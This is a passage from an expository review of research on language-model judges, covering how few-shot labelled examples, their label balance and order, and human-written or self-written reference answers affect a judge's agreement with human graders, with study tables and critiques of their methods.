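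Part of the gain may also come from guessing. Examples show which labels are common, and a model can become more accurate by giving the most common label more often, without understanding the individual items any better. In their main experiment, Khomiakov and Frellsen gave GPT-5 mini 20 examples in its prompt and added increasing amounts of random noise to the measurements. Its accuracy fell significantly on only 49 of 138 classification tasks. On many of the others, its predictions probably depended little on the measurements.

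### Replacing one human label in three

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, covers 18 judges and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. It tests whether a judge could replace one human rater on a panel without making the panel noticeably less consistent.

The test takes three human labels for each item and calculates Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one of the three labels, chosen at random, with the judge's label and calculates alpha again. A small loss is acceptable, up to a tenth of the human disagreement, where disagreement means 1 minus alpha. If the human panel has an alpha of 0.60, the disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04. A mixed panel with an alpha of 0.58 would then get an adjusted difference of

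0.58 − 0.60 + 0.04 = +0.02

Because a single adjusted difference could be due to luck, Omar and colleagues repeat the calculation 300 times, each time drawing a new random sample of the items, with repeats allowed, and new human labels for each item. The judge passes if the 5th percentile of the 300 adjusted differences, the value that only 5% of them fall below, is above zero. Two of the three pairs of labels in a mixed panel involve the judge, so a change in the judge's agreement with people changes the panel's agreement by roughly two thirds as much.

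Every prompt contained the task definition and the dataset's annotation guidelines. Adding five random examples lowered the pass rate slightly, from 37.3% to 35.3% of the 201 combinations of judge and dataset. With the examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets, up from 13, while GPT-5.6 Luna passed on 5 of 17, down from 7.

Omar and colleagues varied the number of examples from 0 to 15 on five of the datasets. In most cases the decision statistic changed little beyond three to five examples, and only four pass-or-fail results changed beyond five. The number of examples mattered more on EPIC, a dataset about irony. On SOMOS, where people rated the quality of synthetic speech, two Gemini models kept improving up to 15 examples. But the human raters on SOMOS hardly agreed (alpha = 0.05), and in the study's simulations even a judge that gave random labels could pass when human alpha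 was below 0.1. The improvement on SOMOS is therefore weak evidence that the judges learned a human standard.

A pass rate conceals changes that don't cross the threshold. Averaging the published alphas of the mixed panels across judges, without and with five examples, gives a different picture for four of the text datasets:

| Dataset | Human panel | Mixed panel, five proprietary judges | Mixed panel, six small open-weight judges |
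|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of loneliness | 0.90 | 0.46 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.42 |
| Severity of hate speech | 0.53 | 0.47 → 0.47 | 0.30 → 0.41 |
| Restaurant star ratings (CEBaB) | 0.72 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.78 → 0.78 |
| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | 0.60 | 0.58 → 0.55 | 0.43 → 0.40 |

Labelled examples brought all eleven judges closer to human judgements on loneliness, some by a wide margin, but none passed. The examples helped only the small models on hate speech and made almost no difference to the star ratings. All five proprietary judges did slightly worse on the summaries when given examples.

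Omar and colleagues drew the examples at random but do not report whether they excluded the 300 scored items. Some overlap is likely for one dataset, of preferences between generated videos, because only 300 items had enough human labels for the test. Even if all the examples came from the scored items, the item being graded would appear among the judge's five random examples only about 1.7% of the time. That is too rare to explain the gain on loneliness, although examples that share a source with the graded item could also have an effect.

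### Format, thresholds and local conventions

Labelled examples could help a judge by showing what an answer should look like, where the boundary between two labels lies, and how a particular group of people uses a scale. But they also lengthen the prompt, which may make the judge follow its instructions less closely.

Labelled examples can increase a judge's measured agreement by teaching it the output format, without improving its judgment. If a program expects a single word and the judge begins with an explanation, the program may cut off the output or fail to read it, and then count the item as a disagreement. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) observed this problem in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, with models that were answering benchmark questions rather than judging. They ran the models without examples and compared the scores with those from HELM, an earlier large evaluation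 that used few-shot prompts. The average correlation between the scores was 0.74 on ten of the shared benchmarks but only 0.25 on four others.

When Desai and colleagues read the outputs for those four benchmarks, they found that the low scores came from badly formatted answers rather than a lack of ability. On one benchmark, Llama 2 70B produced no answers that could be scored. Several of the benchmarks allowed only 25 tokens (pieces of words) for the answer. That was enough when examples had taught a model to answer directly, but not when it began with an explanation. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples.

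Format explains much less of the results for judges. In the MT-Bench experiment, GPT-4 made no formatting errors even without examples, so its gain in consistency must have another cause. Claude-v1 made slightly more formatting errors with examples than without (3.8% against 1.2%). Khomiakov and Frellsen checked every output against a required format, so formatting probably doesn't explain most of their gain, though they don't report how many outputs failed the check. Developers can measure the effect of formatting on their own judge by counting unreadable outputs separately from wrong verdicts.

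There is better evidence that judges put the boundaries between labels in the wrong place. Besides adding examples, van den Burg and colleagues tried correcting the verdicts afterwards, replacing each of the judge's labels with the human label that most often accompanied it in a labelled sample. For the medical replies, the judges tended to answer "non-serious" where a nurse had chosen "not medical". The substitution raised Claude's accuracy from 5.6% to 79.9%, whereas examples in the prompt raised it only to 8.6%.

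The substitution improved accuracy on this task substantially with only one or two labelled items per category. A few labels therefore contained the necessary information, but the judges did not use it when the labels were in the prompt. One reason may be that the substitution uses both the judge's own verdicts and the human labels, which reveals the judge's systematic error, whereas an example in a prompt doesn't include the label the judge would have given.

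Such a correction can also raise accuracy without making a judge better at telling good responses from bad ones. When the judges rated the fluency of summaries, it brought all three to almost the same accuracy (79.7%, 79.7% and 80.2%), as would happen if nearly every summary received the most common human score. Mixtral's large gain from examples on the coherence of reasoning may have a similar cause, since the substitution produced nearly the same accuracy (89.0%) as the examples did (86.3%).

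The many-shot experiment also suggests that examples affect how a judge uses its scale. When Song and colleagues added problems and solutions without their evaluations, consistency hardly changed. Including the scores and explanations made GPT-4o more consistent, but on its own scale rather than a human one.

The pattern across Omar and colleagues' datasets best fits the idea that examples convey local conventions. The people who rated loneliness agreed almost perfectly with one another, but the judges were far off when given the same guidelines. The raters evidently shared an understanding that the guidelines didn't convey, and five examples conveyed part of it. Star ratings for restaurants are so familiar that examples could add little. For hate speech, the large models may already have had the information that the small ones got from the examples. The tables of measurements in Khomiakov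 and Frellsen's work are an extreme case, because the link between the numbers and the label may be specific to one dataset.

Van den Burg and colleagues suggest that the longer prompts may have made it harder for the judges to follow the instructions, or approached the models' input limit. The losses on SummEval in their study and in Omar and colleagues' are consistent with this, since an example there may need a whole news article as well as its summary. But length alone isn't necessarily harmful. GPT-4o's consistency kept rising with prompts of about 50,000 characters, and Khomiakov and Frellsen's models were still improving at 20 examples. None of these studies added irrelevant text of the same length as the examples, which would have separated the effect of length from that of content. The losses in van den Burg and colleagues' experiment could also come from showing one example per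 label, which makes rare scores look as common as frequent ones.

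## Experiments that change which examples are shown

Two prompts with the same number of labelled examples can lead a model to judge very differently. The model may respond to the proportion of acceptances among the examples, their order or a mistaken verdict, as well as to the standard the examples are meant to convey. The largest published effect comes from a set of four examples, three of which had the verdict "Yes".

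### Three acceptances out of four

In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) tested whether a judge becomes more lenient when most of its examples are acceptances. One model watched videos and answered questions about them. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, then compared each answer with the correct one and accepted or rejected it. The questions came from NExT-QA, where correct answers are often phrases, and MSVD-QA, where most are single words.

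The experiment had four steps:

1. Ahmad and colleagues drew five sets of four examples from NExT-QA's training data. Each example consisted of a question, the correct answer, a generated answer and a Yes or No verdict.
2. One set had one Yes, two sets had two and one had three. They left the fifth set out of this comparison because they had drawn it before they began to control the verdicts.
3. They took 200 test questions from each benchmark and kept the generated answers identical under every prompt, so that only the judge's examples could change its verdicts.
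4. Two people labelled each answer without seeing the judge's verdict. They agreed on 85% of the NExT-QA answers and 86% of the MSVD-QA answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled the rest.

People accepted 56.5% of the NExT-QA answers and 63.5% of the MSVD-QA answers. The agreement and kappa figures below follow from the published error counts:

| Examples marked Yes | Judge accepts | Wrongful acceptances | Wrongful rejections | Agreement | Kappa |
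|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NExT-QA** | | | | | |
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 68.5% | 0.36 |
| 2 of 4 | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 59.0% | 0.17 |
| 2 of 4 (another set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 65.5% | 0.30 |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 63.5% | 0.19 |
| **MSVD-QA** | | | | | |
| 1 of 4 | 64.0% | 31 | 30 | 69.5% | 0.34 |
| 2 of 4 | 61.5% | 35 | 39 | 63.0% | 0.21 |
| 2 of 4 (another set) | 66.0% | 32 | 27 | 70.5% | 0.35 |
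| 3 of 4 | 83.0% | 52 | 13 | 67.5% | 0.21 |

With three examples marked Yes, the judge accepted 66 of the 87 NExT-QA answers that people had rejected. With one marked Yes, it accepted 33 of them, and its overall acceptance rate was close to the human rate on both benchmarks. The examples made the judge lenient when too many were marked Yes, but not strict when too many were marked No.

Percent agreement alone would not have revealed this, because on both benchmarks agreement with the Yes-heavy set fell between the levels for the two balanced sets. But benchmarks of this kind report the judge's acceptance rate as the accuracy of the model that wrote the answers. On the full NExT-QA test set, the acceptance rate was 82.2% with the Yes-heavy set and averaged 55.4% with the other three.

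The two balanced sets also had different kappas on NExT-QA (0.17 and 0.30). Balancing the verdicts kept the judge's acceptance rate near the human rate, but it didn't ensure that the judge accepted the right answers.

### A shift in the token scores

The judge's verdict was whichever of the words "Yes" and "No" the model gave the higher score. Let *m* be the Yes score minus the No score for a particular answer, and let *b* be the amount that the examples add to this difference. The judge accepts when

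*m* + *b* > 0

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that mostly-Yes examples make *b* positive, as earlier research found for models that classify text. They add that the judge already tends to accept answers, so a shift towards Yes moves many borderline answers over the threshold, while a shift towards No must first offset that tendency.

This explanation also assumes that more answers lie just below the threshold than just above it, so that equal pushes in opposite directions change different numbers of verdicts. The judge would have to be nearly undecided about many of the answers it rejected and fairly sure of those it accepted. The token scores would show whether this was true, but Ahmad and colleagues did not record them.

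The error counts barely support the explanation. With balanced examples, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did in three of four cases, so it was not obviously inclined to accept. On NExT-QA, the No-heavy set also produced fewer wrongful rejections (30) than either balanced set (42 and 36), although a push towards No should have produced at least as many.

The design doesn't rule out other causes. Only one set was heavy in Yes verdicts and only one in No verdicts, so any peculiarity of those few examples could have affected the results. The Yes-heavy set also had a different mix of questions. It had one about causes, two about the order of events and one descriptive question, while the other sets had two about causes, one about order and one descriptive. Ahmad and colleagues reply that the acceptance rate differed by only about 9 points between question types. But that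 difference measures how the judge treats answers to each type of question, and a type could still have a large influence when it appears among the examples.

Results from prompts with a single example offer some independent support. Acceptance on the full test sets was higher when the example was one of the two marked Yes than when it was one of the two marked No, by an average of 5.1 points on NExT-QA and 7.4 on MSVD-QA. On MSVD-QA, however, acceptance differed by 12 points between the two examples marked No. The experiment used one small judge and yes-or-no verdicts, so it doesn't show how the examples would affect a larger model or scores on a five-point scale.

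### Length or content

All the sets in the comparison had four examples, so prompt length is an unlikely cause of the jump in acceptances. Length could still explain why examples sometimes make a judge worse than it is with none. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, Ovcharov (2026) tried to separate the effects of length and content, though for classification rather than judging. Twelve open-weight models sorted Ukrainian news by topic and court decisions by outcome. Among the ten that gave usable answers, examples raised accuracy by an average of 24 points on the news and 3.4 on the court decisions. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model that lost accuracy on both tasks.

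A model represents the text it has read as a long list of numbers. Ovcharov measured how much the examples changed this list at the point where the model gives its answer, using 1 minus the cosine similarity between the lists with and without examples. For Llama 3.3 70B, the examples changed the list by 0.319 and random text of the same length changed it by 0.252, so length could account for 79% of the examples' effect.

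The remaining 0.067 was the lowest among the ten models with usable answers. Models with a larger remainder tended to gain more from examples on the news task, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (0.50 without the most extreme model). The content of the examples therefore seems to help more often than it harms. But random text was a control only for the internal numbers, so it can't show whether a longer prompt lowers accuracy by itself.

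Attention masking is a more direct test. Ovcharov left the examples in Llama's prompt but stopped the final position, where the model produces its answer, from attending to them. Accuracy on the news task rose from 55.9% to 59.3%, compared with 58.3% without examples. The prompt was as long as before, so the content of the examples must have caused the loss. However, the gain is only seven more correct answers out of 204 items, and the model was a compressed version of Llama.

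The result makes it plausible that examples can bias a judge towards a wrong verdict, but it doesn't show that the proportion of labels is the cause. Masking only the words "Yes" and "No" in the examples given to Ahmad and colleagues' judge would test their explanation directly.

### One draw or several

Ahmad and colleagues also used the five sets to see how much results depend on the particular example drawn. These are the judge's acceptance rates on the full test sets when the prompt had one example:

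| | No example | Each of five examples, lowest to highest | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 55.1% | 53.1, 58.4, 58.7, 63.6, 71.2 | 61.0% |
| MSVD-QA | 77.7% | 65.0, 73.1, 77.0, 78.1, 78.7 | 74.4% |

The results on NExT-QA span 18 points. A researcher who drew only the best example would have reported a gain of 16.09 points over the zero-shot prompt, but the average gain was 5.88 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.126). With so few draws, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 14. The example with the highest rate on NExT-QA lowered the rate on MSVD-QA by 4.6 points.

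These figures reflect both the judge and the model that answered the questions, because that model saw the examples too. Ahmad and colleagues think the examples encouraged it to write longer answers, which suited NExT-QA, where answers are phrases, but not MSVD-QA, where they are single words. If so, the study doesn't explain why the model's answers to the 200 checked questions were identical under every prompt. A higher acceptance rate also doesn't necessarily mean that the judge agrees more closely with people.

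Results looked steadier with four examples than with one when the Yes-heavy set was excluded, with rates on NExT-QA ranging only from 53.6% to 57.9%. Including that set widens the range to almost 29 points, and a developer who draws a single set cannot tell whether it is the exceptional one.

Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, provide a cleaner measurement because they scored judges on a fixed set of 600 English–Russian translations. They compared the errors GPT-5.2 marked in each translation with those marked by professional linguists. From a separate pool, they drew five sets of examples at each of four sizes: one, two, four and eight. Results were noticeably less stable with one example than with two or more, and adding examples changed the average only modestly. The pool contained translations of only eight source texts, so the larger sets may have resembled one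 another, which would make their results look more stable than those from a larger pool.

### The last example

The order of the examples can matter as well as their labels. In *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring*, Yoshida (2024) had six versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 grade 72 essays by English learners. The prompts had up to three examples, with high, medium and low scores in every possible arrangement. Yoshida tested each arrangement with three different sets of example essays, none of which were among the 72.

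The last example had the most influence on the scores. For the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, the published coefficients imply that ending the examples with a high-scoring essay rather than a low-scoring one raised the grade by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, with the mix of example scores held constant. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the difference was about 0.06 points.

The mix itself had small and inconsistent effects on the grades. With the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, more low-scoring examples led to slightly higher grades, and no version of GPT-4 showed a significant effect. Some judges may therefore not follow the majority of their examples as strongly as the video judge seemed to. Order may also have contributed to the video result, because Ahmad and colleagues kept the order within each set fixed, and a set with three Yes verdicts out of four is likely to end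 with a Yes.

Kubesch, Huber and Havas (2026), in *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models*, found a similar effect in Llama 3.3 70B. In one of their methods, the model graded several example essays, receiving the human grade after each, and then graded the target essay. Its grades were too harsh when the examples went from best to worst and too generous when they went from worst to best. Mixed orders worked less well for the good and bad essays. Kubesch and colleagues describe these comparisons as test runs and give no figures.

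### Similar, borderline and badly labelled examples

Instead of giving every response the same examples, a developer can have a program find labelled responses that resemble the one being judged. Zhao, Silva and Poulsen (2025), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders*, tried this on short answers by students. Each prompt had no examples, five random ones or the five most similar. These are GPT-4o's correlations with the instructors' grades:

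| Dataset | No examples | Five random | Five most similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (data structures) | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| SAF (computer networks) | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| SciEntsBank (school science) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

These gains are much larger than the typical gain from adding examples, probably because all the examples were same-source and the prompt had no reference answer. The most similar example might make the same point in other words, and the judge could then copy its grade. Similar examples didn't always work better than random ones. On a sample of 200 SAF answers, the correlation for the reasoning model o1-preview fell from 0.81 with random examples to 0.78 with similar ones.

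The results for longer texts are less clear. When Kubesch and colleagues put the single most similar exam into the prompt, weighted kappa for the final grade, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, rose from 0.29 to 0.48. With the seven most similar exams, it rose only to 0.38. A fixed set of one very good, one average and one very bad exam reached 0.46, almost as high as the best retrieval result. In the method where the model first graded the examples itself, retrieval by similarity did not help, and the grades drifted towards those of the latest examples.

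In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) cite an earlier comparison of seven ways to choose examples for a model that judges search relevance. It found that the examples should come from the same query as the document being judged. Saha and colleagues consider this impractical when there are many queries, since people would have to label documents for every one.

Similar examples may be most useful when their grades differ, because they show where the boundary between grades lies. *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for pairs of similar answers with different grades. It also writes explanations of why each answer earned its grade and not the next one up or down. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, accuracy on a set of physics answers was 0.75 with random examples, 0.78 with similar ones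 and 0.92 with the ones the program chose.

An older program, which also tries many sets of examples on validation data but doesn't look for borderline pairs, reached 0.90, so most of that gain did not come from the pairs. The new program's advantage was larger in chemistry (0.80 against 0.76) and teacher education (0.71 against 0.66), but each task there had only about 33 to 47 test answers, so 5 points is about two answers per task. The new program also presents the pairs together with their explanations, so it is unclear whether either would help alone.

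Whether a single example is good or bad seems to matter less. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had GPT-5.4 score four responses to each of 1,753 requests and counted how often the best response got the highest score. This happened 71.7% of the time without an example, 72.4% with a good response as the example and 73.8% with a bad one. An example from a different category of request also gave 72.4%. GPT-5.4 had scored the examples too, so they contained no information about how people use the scale.

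The small benefit of the bad example fell to 0.2 points when Lail and Markham averaged eight scores for each response (81.7% with the example, 81.5% without). A one-sentence criterion for the category of request still added 2.1 points under the same averaging. The example had probably helped by making the scores less variable, which averaging also does.

Badly labelled examples can be worse than none. Popov and colleagues compared three sources of examples for their translation judge. The zero-shot prompt, which already contained short illustrations of the types of error, had an F1 score of 39.3. Examples from the annotations of a public translation competition lowered the average to 37.0, and all three runs fell below the zero-shot result. Examples labelled by a single expert made little difference, and only those with labels that several experts had agreed on improved the results consistently.

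The competition's annotators had marked 12.3% of the errors that experts found in the test translations, so their examples may have taught the judge to ignore most errors. But the three sources also contained different texts, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Examples from all three sources improved the judge's ability to pick the better of two translations.

### Choosing and testing a set

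Equal numbers of accepted and rejected responses among the examples are a sensible default. Ahmad and colleagues point out that developers usually choose good responses as examples, which can make the judge too lenient. Translation researchers had a similar concern earlier, and *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) rejected sets of examples that lacked a balance of major and minor errors.

A balanced set of examples is less certain to be the right choice when people accept nearly every answer. People accepted 56.5% and 63.5% of the video answers, so a balanced set also roughly matched the true proportion, and we can't tell from the experiment whether the balance or the match mattered. When the true proportion is far from balanced, a developer can try both a balanced set and a matching one, and compare wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections separately. The verdict of the last example should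 also vary between draws, because otherwise even a balanced set could push the judge in one direction.

Ahmad and colleagues recommend at least four draws, reported as an average with a standard deviation. The uncertainty that remains after averaging depends on the prompt. The one-example results on NExT-QA had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so an average of five draws has a standard error of about 3. Without the Yes-heavy set, the four-example results had a standard deviation of 2, so an average of four draws has a standard error of 1. Putting several examples in each prompt therefore takes less compute than averaging many prompts with one example each. Reporting only the best draw would be leakage if the same labelled items were used to choose it and to score it.

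Comparing the judge with a zero-shot prompt that has the same instructions, on the same items, shows whether the examples are worth including. If the judge's final score is an average of several samples, the zero-shot score should be too, since the gain in Lail and Markham's experiment disappeared under that comparison.

The comparison also needs repeating when the judge changes. Saha and colleagues had two models highlight the relevant passages in documents, using three sets of six examples. On one of their two collections, the set with the longest documents gave Llama 3.1 8B its best F1 score, averaged over queries, and GPT-4.1 mini its worst. An update to the same model can also reverse a result. In Yoshida's experiment, ending the examples with a low-scoring essay raised agreement with the human graders for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and lowered it for the November version.

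## Reference answers where one answer is right

A reference answer should help a judge most when the judge could not have found the right answer itself.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) gave six language models this problem in *No Free Labels*. A company leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year. How does the lease affect its accounts for 2023? Under the accounting rule for cheap items, the company spreads the total of $21,000 evenly over the two years. Nine months of the lease fall in 2023, so the expense is $7,875, of which the company still owes $4,875.

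A judge that hasn't learned the rule might calculate the expense as the $3,000 paid in 2023. It would then accept a response with that mistake and reject a correct one. Without a reference, the judge has to solve the problem before it can grade, so an error in its solution becomes an error in its verdict. A reference reduces the task to checking whether the response reaches the same figures by valid steps.

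Some questions are easier to check than to solve. One MT-Bench question asks for a value of x that makes 4x³ − 9x − 14 equal to zero. A judge that can't solve the equation can still check a proposed answer of 2 by substituting it, which gives 32 − 18 − 14 = 0. A reference answer should therefore help less on this question than on the one about the telephone lease, where a wrong answer looks as reasonable as the right one to a judge that doesn't know the rule.

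### Mathematics in MT-Bench

A judge can also misgrade answers to a question it can solve. In an early example from Zheng and colleagues (2023), a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. GPT-4 got the right total, $280, when it answered the question without other responses to judge. When it judged two wrong responses, $115 and $295, it worked out the right subtotals ($100, $90 and $90) but added them up to $295 and declared the second response correct.

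Zheng and colleagues measured how often GPT-4, acting as a judge, called an incorrect answer correct. It compared two weak models' answers to ten mathematics questions and saw each pair in both orders, giving 20 verdicts. With the default prompt, 14 verdicts contained this error. Telling GPT-4 to solve the question before grading reduced the number to 6, but it often copied mistakes from the responses into its own working. So Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 answer each question in a separate call, without seeing the responses, and put that answer into the judge's prompt as the reference. This reduced the number to 3.

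Twenty verdicts are too few to show that 3 failures are better than 6. The drop from 14 is unlikely to be due to chance, but both new prompts also narrowed the criteria to correctness and helpfulness, which may explain part of the drop.

The reference in this experiment was GPT-4's own answer, so it could only help where GPT-4 solved the question correctly. MT-Bench also came with references written by GPT-4 for its 40 mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of them either were wrong or reached the right final answer through invalid reasoning. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The area is 3, but the reference gives 0 because of a sign error and explains that the three points lie on a line, so a judge that relies on it will reject every correct response.

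### Human, machine-written and wrong references

Krumdick and colleagues corrected the faulty references and added BFF-Bench, a set of 160 new questions about business and finance. Financial analysts wrote these questions and their reference answers, spending about an hour on each question. Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses.

Three people graded each response as correct, incorrect or "not sure". The analysts graded the finance responses, and analysts and researchers graded the others. Graders counted a response as incorrect if any part of it was wrong. Krumdick and colleagues then dropped the 14% of responses that had no majority for "correct" or "incorrect".

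Five of the six models served as judges. They reasoned before each verdict, and Krumdick and colleagues took the majority of five attempts. In one test, the judge had to pick the correct response from a pair in which exactly one was correct. The April 2026 revision of the study gives these kappas with the human labels, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself:

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
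|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| | Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| | Incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| | Incorrect | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| | Incorrect | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Correct | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| | Incorrect | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

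Without a human reference, every judge agreed much less with people on the questions it had answered incorrectly. Using its own answer as the reference raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on the questions it had answered correctly, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on those it had answered incorrectly. A human reference raised kappa on the incorrectly answered questions to 0.83. Wrong answers were common, as GPT-4o answered 68.1% of the finance questions correctly and the other four judges between 36.3% and 51.9%.

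A human reference again helped every judge when judges graded one response at a time. The small Qwen model reached an overall kappa of 0.63 with a human reference, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4o without a reference. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore gain more from correct references than from a larger judge.

In the single-response test with human references, GPT-4o's kappa was surprisingly higher on the questions it had answered incorrectly (0.81) than on those it had answered correctly (0.59). Kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong responses, which differs between the two groups. By F1 score, GPT-4o did about equally well on both (0.84 and 0.86). The pairwise test avoids this problem because every pair contains one correct and one incorrect response.

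Krumdick and colleagues also tested what makes a reference useful. They took the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, so that its answers could serve as verified machine-written references. They also made wrong references by editing the human ones, keeping the style but changing the final answer, and random references by taking the answer to another question. These are the kappas across the five judges:

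| Reference | All these questions | Judge's own answer correct | Judge's own answer incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Written by GPT-4o, verified by people | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

(The random references have a higher kappa on all the questions than on either group. This can happen because combining the groups changes the mix of right and wrong responses.)

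A wrong reference lowered agreement far more than an unrelated one. Judges given a wrong reference rarely accepted incorrect responses but rejected many correct ones, as expected if they treated the reference as correct. They presumably ignored an unrelated reference because it didn't fit the question.

Verified machine-written references (0.61 ± 0.07) came close to human-written ones (0.69 ± 0.06), and the confidence intervals overlap. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that people can check a model's answers instead of writing references themselves.

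The remaining gap may arise because the graders saw the human reference and were told to treat it as correct, even if they found an error in it. A judge given the same reference therefore relied on the same source as the graders. For example, one published reference calculates the ratio of a loan to the value of its collateral. It first subtracts from the collateral's value the part of the loan that the sponsor must retain, and gets 34.53%. Without this step the ratio is 33.26%. A judge without the reference could easily leave the step out and disagree with the graders, whichever method is better finance. A judge can thus learn a convention as well as a fact from a reference, much as it can from labelled examples.

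This shared source can't explain most of the benefit. The graders did not use GPT-4o's answers as their standard, yet verified GPT-4o references raised kappa from 0.22 to 0.52 where the judge's own answer was incorrect. The 0.52 may be slightly too high for another reason. The judges also graded GPT-4o's own responses, and the decision is easy when the response and the reference are the same answer.

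The judges did more than look for shared words. Given the same human references, METEOR, an older measure of word overlap, reached a kappa of only 0.28 in choosing the correct response from a pair. But even with reference answers, the judges that Thakur and colleagues tested on trivia tended to accept doubtful responses.

### What a judge's own answer can repair

A judge can write its own reference answer for the price of one more call, which is cheaper than paying a person to write one. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined when this helps. Their eleven judges marked the answers of three weaker models as correct or incorrect on 21 tasks. The largest group of tasks came from MMLU Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects.

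The judges had much higher F1 scores on questions they could answer themselves, but this may not mean that they graded those questions better. On MMLU Pro, Llama 3.1 405B scored 88.8% on the questions it had answered correctly and 32.7% on the others. The weaker models also did better on the questions that the judges found easy, so more of the responses there were correct. The judges tended to accept too many responses, and on MMLU Pro the share they accepted was 11 to 22 points higher than the share that was correct. A judge that accepts nearly everything will score well on easy questions without using any knowledge.

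To remove this effect, Lin and colleagues calculated a partial correlation. For each question, let G be 1 if the judge answers it correctly, J be 1 if the judge's verdict on the response is right, and A be 1 if the response is correct (each is otherwise 0). With r for the ordinary correlation between two of these, the partial correlation is

r(G, J given A) = (r_GJ − r_GA × r_JA) / √((1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_JA²))

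When judges reasoned step by step without a reference on MMLU Pro, the correlation between solving and judging was between 0.13 and 0.29 after controlling for whether the response was correct. Lin and colleagues call this a weak association and conclude that the two abilities are largely independent.

That conclusion is too strong. Suppose that a judge solves half of the questions and gives the right verdict on 75% of the responses. Leaving the third variable aside, a correlation of 0.25 would mean that it gives the right verdict about 86% of the time on questions it can solve and 64% of the time on the rest, a difference large enough to matter to developers. Easy questions also can't explain the large differences in the pairs that Krumdick and colleagues used, since each pair contains one correct and one incorrect response.

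Lin and colleagues then gave each judge its own earlier answer as the reference. The partial correlation on MMLU Pro rose to between 0.41 and 0.59, and the average rise across their three main datasets was about 0.35. Part of this rise follows from the method, because a judge that only compares each response with its own answer will be right whenever that answer is right, and will reject every correct response whenever it is wrong. This makes its verdicts depend on its own accuracy, so the higher correlation doesn't mean that the verdicts improved.

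On MMLU Pro, a reference answer written by the judge itself worked better than step-by-step judging only for judges that answered more than about half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to differ on other datasets.

The threshold arises because using a judge's own answer as the reference can improve its verdicts when that answer is right but makes them worse when it is wrong. On MMLU Pro, when judges knew the answer and the response was wrong, their F1 scores were between 0.46 and 0.75 without a reference and between 0.78 and 0.97 with their own answer as the reference. Krumdick and colleagues' pairwise test of five judges shows the same pattern. Using the judges' own answers as references raised kappa for all five on questions they had answered correctly, but for none on questions they had answered incorrectly.

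A self-written reference therefore fixes errors like the one in the bookstore question, where GPT-4 could solve the problem but was misled by the responses. It can't supply knowledge the judge lacks, and it makes the judge more confident in its own mistakes. It also increases the judge's bias towards its own responses, since a response and a reference from the same model are likely to contain the same error. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges wrongly accepted their own responses more often than other models' responses, and that the gap was especially large when the judge wrote its own reference or had none.

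### When the judge rejects the reference

All of this assumes that a judge uses the reference it receives. Krumdick and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o sometimes did not. One of their deliberately wrong references swapped the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account. GPT-4o noted the inaccuracies and accepted a correct response despite the reference.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, studied this behaviour systematically with 13 judges. They took questions with short factual answers from four datasets: NQ-Open, PopQA, SciQ (school science) and FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. They then replaced each reference with a wrong one, in one of two main ways:

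- A random swap used another answer of the same type from the same dataset. The reference for the best goalkeeper of the 2006 World Cup changed from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who is not a footballer.
- A plausible swap used a believable mistake written by GPT-5, such as the German goalkeeper Jens Lehmann.

Lee and colleagues kept only plausible swaps that all 13 judges considered wrong. For each question, they generated one response giving the original answer and one giving the swapped answer. The judge saw each response with each reference and had to accept the response if it matched the reference. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means following the reference, whether or not it is true.

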